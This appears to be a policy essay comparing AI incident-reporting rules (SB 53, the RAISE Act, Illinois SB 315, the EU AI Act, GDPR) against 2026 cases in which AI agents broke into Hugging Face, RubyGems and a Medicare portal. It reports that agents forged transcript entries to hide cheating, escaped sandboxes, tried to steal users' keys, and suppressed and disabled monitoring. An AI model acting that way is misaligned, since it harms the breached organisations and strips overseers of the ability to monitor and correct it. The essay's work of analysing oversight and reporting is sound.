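- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.

Before passing the bill, the legislature limited some categories on this list to incidents that result in harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry. The act's whistleblower protections still use a wider definition, which covers the theft of weights even if it only damages property.

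| Rules | What a developer must report | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | The four kinds of incident above | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour duty, a suitable authority such as the police | Anonymous yearly totals from 2027 |
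| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Much the same | 72 hours; 24 hours if the danger is imminent | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly reports from 2028 |
| Illinois, SB 315 (main duties from 2028) | Much the same | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; 24 hours if the danger is imminent | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Yearly totals; a summary of each audit |
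| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing by right |
| US securities rules | Material cyber incidents at a listed company | Four business days after the company judges the incident material | Securities and Exchange Commission | The filing itself |

The version of New York's law that the legislature passed in 2025 went further than California's by also counting as an incident a model acting without a user's request, if this was evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. The final text, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, defines catastrophic risk as California's law does, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The main remaining difference in incident reporting is New York's shorter deadline, according to *New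 York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

In Illinois, the reporting period starts earlier. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the 72 hours run from when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A developer therefore can't postpone the deadline by leaving its investigation unfinished. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that they apply to a failure to report.

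The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. The Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, and gives signatories five days to report them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused.

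The securities rules protect investors in the company whose systems an incident endangers. If a listed developer's model breaks into somebody else's database, the developer does not have to file anything under these rules unless its own systems or data are also at risk. The rules did not apply to any of the organisations in the three cases below, because none was listed at the time.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares the reporting deadlines, some of which are a flat 72 hours while others vary with severity. For the events of 2026, the definitions mattered more than the deadlines. None of these rules requires the developer to notify the affected party.

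### Hugging Face and the deception clause

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. He was clearly right about the criteria for death, injury and catastrophe, because nobody was hurt and nobody has estimated the damage at anywhere near $1 billion.

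There is a stronger case that SB 53's clause on deception applies, because the agents had tried to hide their cheating and had forged entries in their transcripts. The clause makes an exception only for evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking. Mission Local describes the law's entire reporting duty as limited to incidents outside an evaluation, but the exception applies only to the deception clause.

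A lawyer for OpenAI would have a stronger case on catastrophic risk. The known forgeries were small tests, and the agents were trying to pass an exam. But hundreds of agents had joined an attack on a company, and many of them recognized that it was out of bounds. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that shows a "materially increased" risk of a billion-dollar disaster.

Snow gave his answer 16 days before METR and Redwood Research published the evidence of forgery, so he probably had not considered it. In September, a spokesperson for his office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which suggests the office was not inclined to reconsider.

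A later episode may fit the clause better. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If they did this in ordinary work, no exception for evaluations would apply. Outsiders can't find out whether OpenAI filed a report with the state, because SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

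Even if the break-in had qualified, the public would have learned nothing new from the report, because OpenAI established its responsibility on 20 July and published the next day, two weeks before California's deadline. A rule that covered sandbox escapes and allowed 72 hours would have been more useful. After the alert on 27 June, OpenAI would have had to report by 30 June, 11 days before the agents entered Hugging Face. But to prevent the break-in, somebody at the state office would still have had to understand the report and call OpenAI, which is a lot to expect when OpenAI's own staff had decided that the run could continue.

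Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. OpenAI opposed that bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Its definition of an incident included a model acting autonomously without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Wiener may therefore be right, though OpenAI could have made the same argument about risk. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits, which might have found the weak monitoring even if the break-in didn't count as an incident.

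### RubyGems and the Medicare portal

OpenAI would have faced the deadlines below if California's or New York's definition had covered each event. New York's law was not yet in force.

| | Hugging Face | RubyGems | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI knew by | 20 July | About 11 September, according to Reuters' sources | 12 August |
| Covered by SB 53? | Arguably; the state says no | No | No |
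| End of 72 hours | 23 July | 14 September | 15 August |
| End of 15 days | 4 August | 26 September | 27 August |
| OpenAI told the affected party | 20 July | Apparently not before the researchers published | 10 September |

RubyGems went four days without new registrations and its volunteers lost a good deal of sleep, but nobody was injured. The deception clause doesn't apply either, because the agents deceived RubyGems rather than their developer. If Reuters' sources are right about when OpenAI found out, a shorter deadline wouldn't have helped, because OpenAI couldn't have reported the incident before discovering it.

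The Medicare case is the only one where a deadline might have made a difference. California's 15-day deadline would have passed two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, and New York's 72-hour deadline almost four weeks before. But OpenAI would have sent its report to an office in California. SB 53 lets that office and the attorney general pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. It doesn't mention foreign governments, so Australia would have had to rely on the federal government to forward the news.

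The event falls well short of the definition, since it caused no death, injury or large loss. OpenAI proposed a better trigger in August. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's suggestion that SB 53 require developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Medicare and Hugging Face break-ins and the attempt to steal RubyGems users' keys fit this description. However, the quoted passage is about monitoring and doesn't specify whom the developer would have to tell.

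### Models that never reach the market

The EU AI Act's duties apply once a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI says the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal one it never meant to release. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* concludes that the duty to report may therefore not cover that model. The act's text gives this argument some support, because it excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. On this reading, nobody would have to report break-ins by internal models, which are the most capable and least restricted.

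There are three reasons to doubt that OpenAI could rely on this. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, and a duty to report incidents involving Sol would apply however small its share. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also treat everything a provider builds on one large pre-training run as the same model, so the duty could extend to the internal model if it shared its pre-training with a product. OpenAI has not explained how the two are related. Lastly, OpenAI did send the Commission a report on the German wiki, where the agents were also internal. It may have done so only to be safe, but it evidently thought European reporting could be relevant to unreleased agents.

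If the duty applied to the Hugging Face case, OpenAI would have had to file a report under the code by 25 July, five days after it learned of its role. The Commission would not have had to publish that report. The RubyGems and Medicare portal cases are weaker, because a failed attempt to steal keys and a look at aggregate statistics may not count as "serious" breaches.

### The breached organisation and the developer

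Data-protection law makes whoever holds the data responsible for reporting a breach. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that becomes aware of a breach of personal data has 72 hours to tell its regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. Australia also requires the organisation that holds the information to report a breach, but only when serious harm is likely.

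Hugging Face has many users in Europe, so the GDPR required it to work out within days whether the agents had reached personal data. OpenAI had caused the breach and held the agents' reasoning and messages, but the GDPR did not require it to help. If OpenAI and the Australian officials are right that the agent in the Medicare case reached no one's personal records, neither side had to notify individuals.

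The duty to report a breach falls on the breached organisation, and its deadline doesn't start until it notices something. The AI developer has no duty to report, even if it knows about the breach. If Anthropic had kept quiet about the database that Claude Opus 4.7 entered, and the owner had noticed nothing, the owner would have missed no deadline and its users would have had no way to find out.

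A developer may acquire duties of its own once its agent copies personal data onto the developer's servers. How far these duties go is unsettled, though the Spanish data protection agency's investigation of an alleged breach by an AI agent could provide an early answer. Lawmakers could close most of the gap by adapting the GDPR's rule for contractors, which requires a company that processes data for another to tell it about a breach without undue delay. A similar duty for developers would have required OpenAI to notify Services Australia in August.

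### Inquiries and lawsuits

State attorneys general turned to older powers because the reporting laws gave them little to enforce. In early August, 15 of them told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the Hugging Face intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company later that month. Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

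California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September, followed it with a subpoena and sued on 16 November. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes this as the first suit by a state over the attacks. Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of misleading consumers about how safely it tests its models, which he says breaks the state's Unfair Competition Law. Press accounts of the complaint mention no claim under SB 53, the first state law on frontier AI safety, so California appears to have sued under laws that are not specific to AI.

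During the investigation, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, but it had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time of the suit, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. As the article notes, this doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks. The unpublished incidents may be minor, or OpenAI may still have been investigating them. But the public would not know about them if the state hadn't asked.

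The two sides disagree about how much else OpenAI handed over. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (quoted from CyberScoop in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*). OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri denied stonewalling and said the company had briefed Bonta's office several times. He also said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major developer has found. He has a point, since some other developers' models also broke into outside companies, but this doesn't address the complaint about the subpoenas.

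The complaint also gives new details of the escape of 20 September, after which OpenAI paused training. It alleges that OpenAI's systems detected the agent's behaviour within minutes, but that the run continued for another two hours before people intervened. No court has tested this allegation. If it is true, either the alert ranked too low for OpenAI's new 30-minute rule on pausing runs to apply, or staff did not follow the rule.

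Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The court might count violations differently, for instance by the number of consumers misled, and Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits and change how it tests models. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says that discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, could yield a fuller account of what happened. The evidence could include the internal messages about May and June that no reviewer has seen. Myrow warns that a settlement before trial could keep much of this private.

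Federal inquiries have revealed less. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is conducting an industry-wide investigation, and Myrow notes that such investigations can take years. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September. As a subcommittee chair, he is better placed to obtain a subpoena than Representative Greg Casar, whose letters OpenAI could answer however it chose. Neither the FTC nor Hawley appears to have published findings.

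The European Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in. It can now demand documents and punish a provider that withholds them or gives misleading answers. So far the only public sign of its work on these cases is that it received OpenAI's report on the wiki. Confidentiality rules limit what it may release, so an effective inquiry could go on for a long time without outsiders learning anything from it.

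### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. Its reported terms include stronger internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is not legally binding (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026), though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

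The accord could do some good, since a board committee that received incident reports might have heard about the May message board. But the reported terms don't require anyone to notify affected parties or publish the auditor's findings. Trump promised to name someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. The accord has no legal force, so an overseer can embarrass a company that breaks its word but can't use the accord to fine it.

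Anthropic's pledge of 12 September may achieve more. Dario Amodei committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. An embedded evaluator could see a failure as it happened, whereas METR and Redwood arrived weeks later and had to ask for transcripts. An evaluator working alongside OpenAI's on-call staff on 27 June could have asked why the run was continuing.

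The pledges do not specify who may publish. Evaluators who worked under terms like those of the METR and Redwood review might know about an incident for months without being able to tell the victim. METR's eight-week agreement with Anthropic is the closest so far to the arrangement Amodei described. A pledge would be much more useful if it gave evaluators the right to warn an affected party directly and to state publicly that they had left because the company withheld records.

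In early September, Wiener and the legislators behind the New York and Illinois laws asked for a stricter, third-party-verified pact on the pace of development. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes them as saying the pact would not replace government action. They probably had their own statutes in mind, none of which would have clearly covered the summer's break-ins.

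From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to undergo an annual audit by a third party with no financial interest in them. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit and give the state the full report on request. An auditor who checked incident response at OpenAI would have had reason to ask about the June alert, which the terms of the METR and Redwood review excluded. But a yearly audit might have come ten months after the alert, and the high-level summary might have left the alert out.

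### Objections to wider duties

Regulators who ask for reports of every odd act by an agent will get more than they can read, and could easily miss an important one. Anthropic's wider search of its own records flagged millions of transcripts, and hardly any of them mattered. The number of reports would be manageable if developers had to report only when a model entered, or tried to enter, an outside organisation's systems without permission. OpenAI's 80 or so losses of control, spread over a year, would come to fewer than two reports a week, and some of them might not qualify.

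Congress is considering a law that would require developers to report a wider range of incidents than state laws do. The proposed FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and three of its four triggers for reporting require no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on implementing SB 53. They warn that governments that act too early may get stuck with ineffective rules, while those that wait leave people exposed. They still want California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Snow's answer to the legislature suggests that the state does not yet receive enough.

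Official reports can expose unfixed flaws just as public posts can, because a state office that collects descriptions of working attacks is an attractive target. This risk is a good reason to keep reports confidential, which SB 53 already provides for, and to leave technical detail out of the first report. It does not justify withholding the information from the affected party, since Services Australia could not have fixed the flaw in its portal without knowing about it.

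A duty to report could also discourage developers from looking for incidents, much as ranking developers by their disclosures would. If the duty begins only when a developer discovers an incident, a developer that never looks never has to report anything. A company that expected each discovery to lead to a report, a lawsuit and bad press might choose not to review its old transcripts. OpenAI's proposal to make monitoring compulsory would partly solve this, since a developer could then be at fault for failing to look.

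Lawmakers could go further and protect developers that report an incident promptly from fines for it, while punishing concealment heavily. Wei and Heim's comparison of industries suggests that such a rule would be hard to design. It would also have to let victims sue. Otherwise, OpenAI could have avoided a fine by promptly reporting the RubyGems incident, and the people who spent May removing its agents' packages would have received no compensation.
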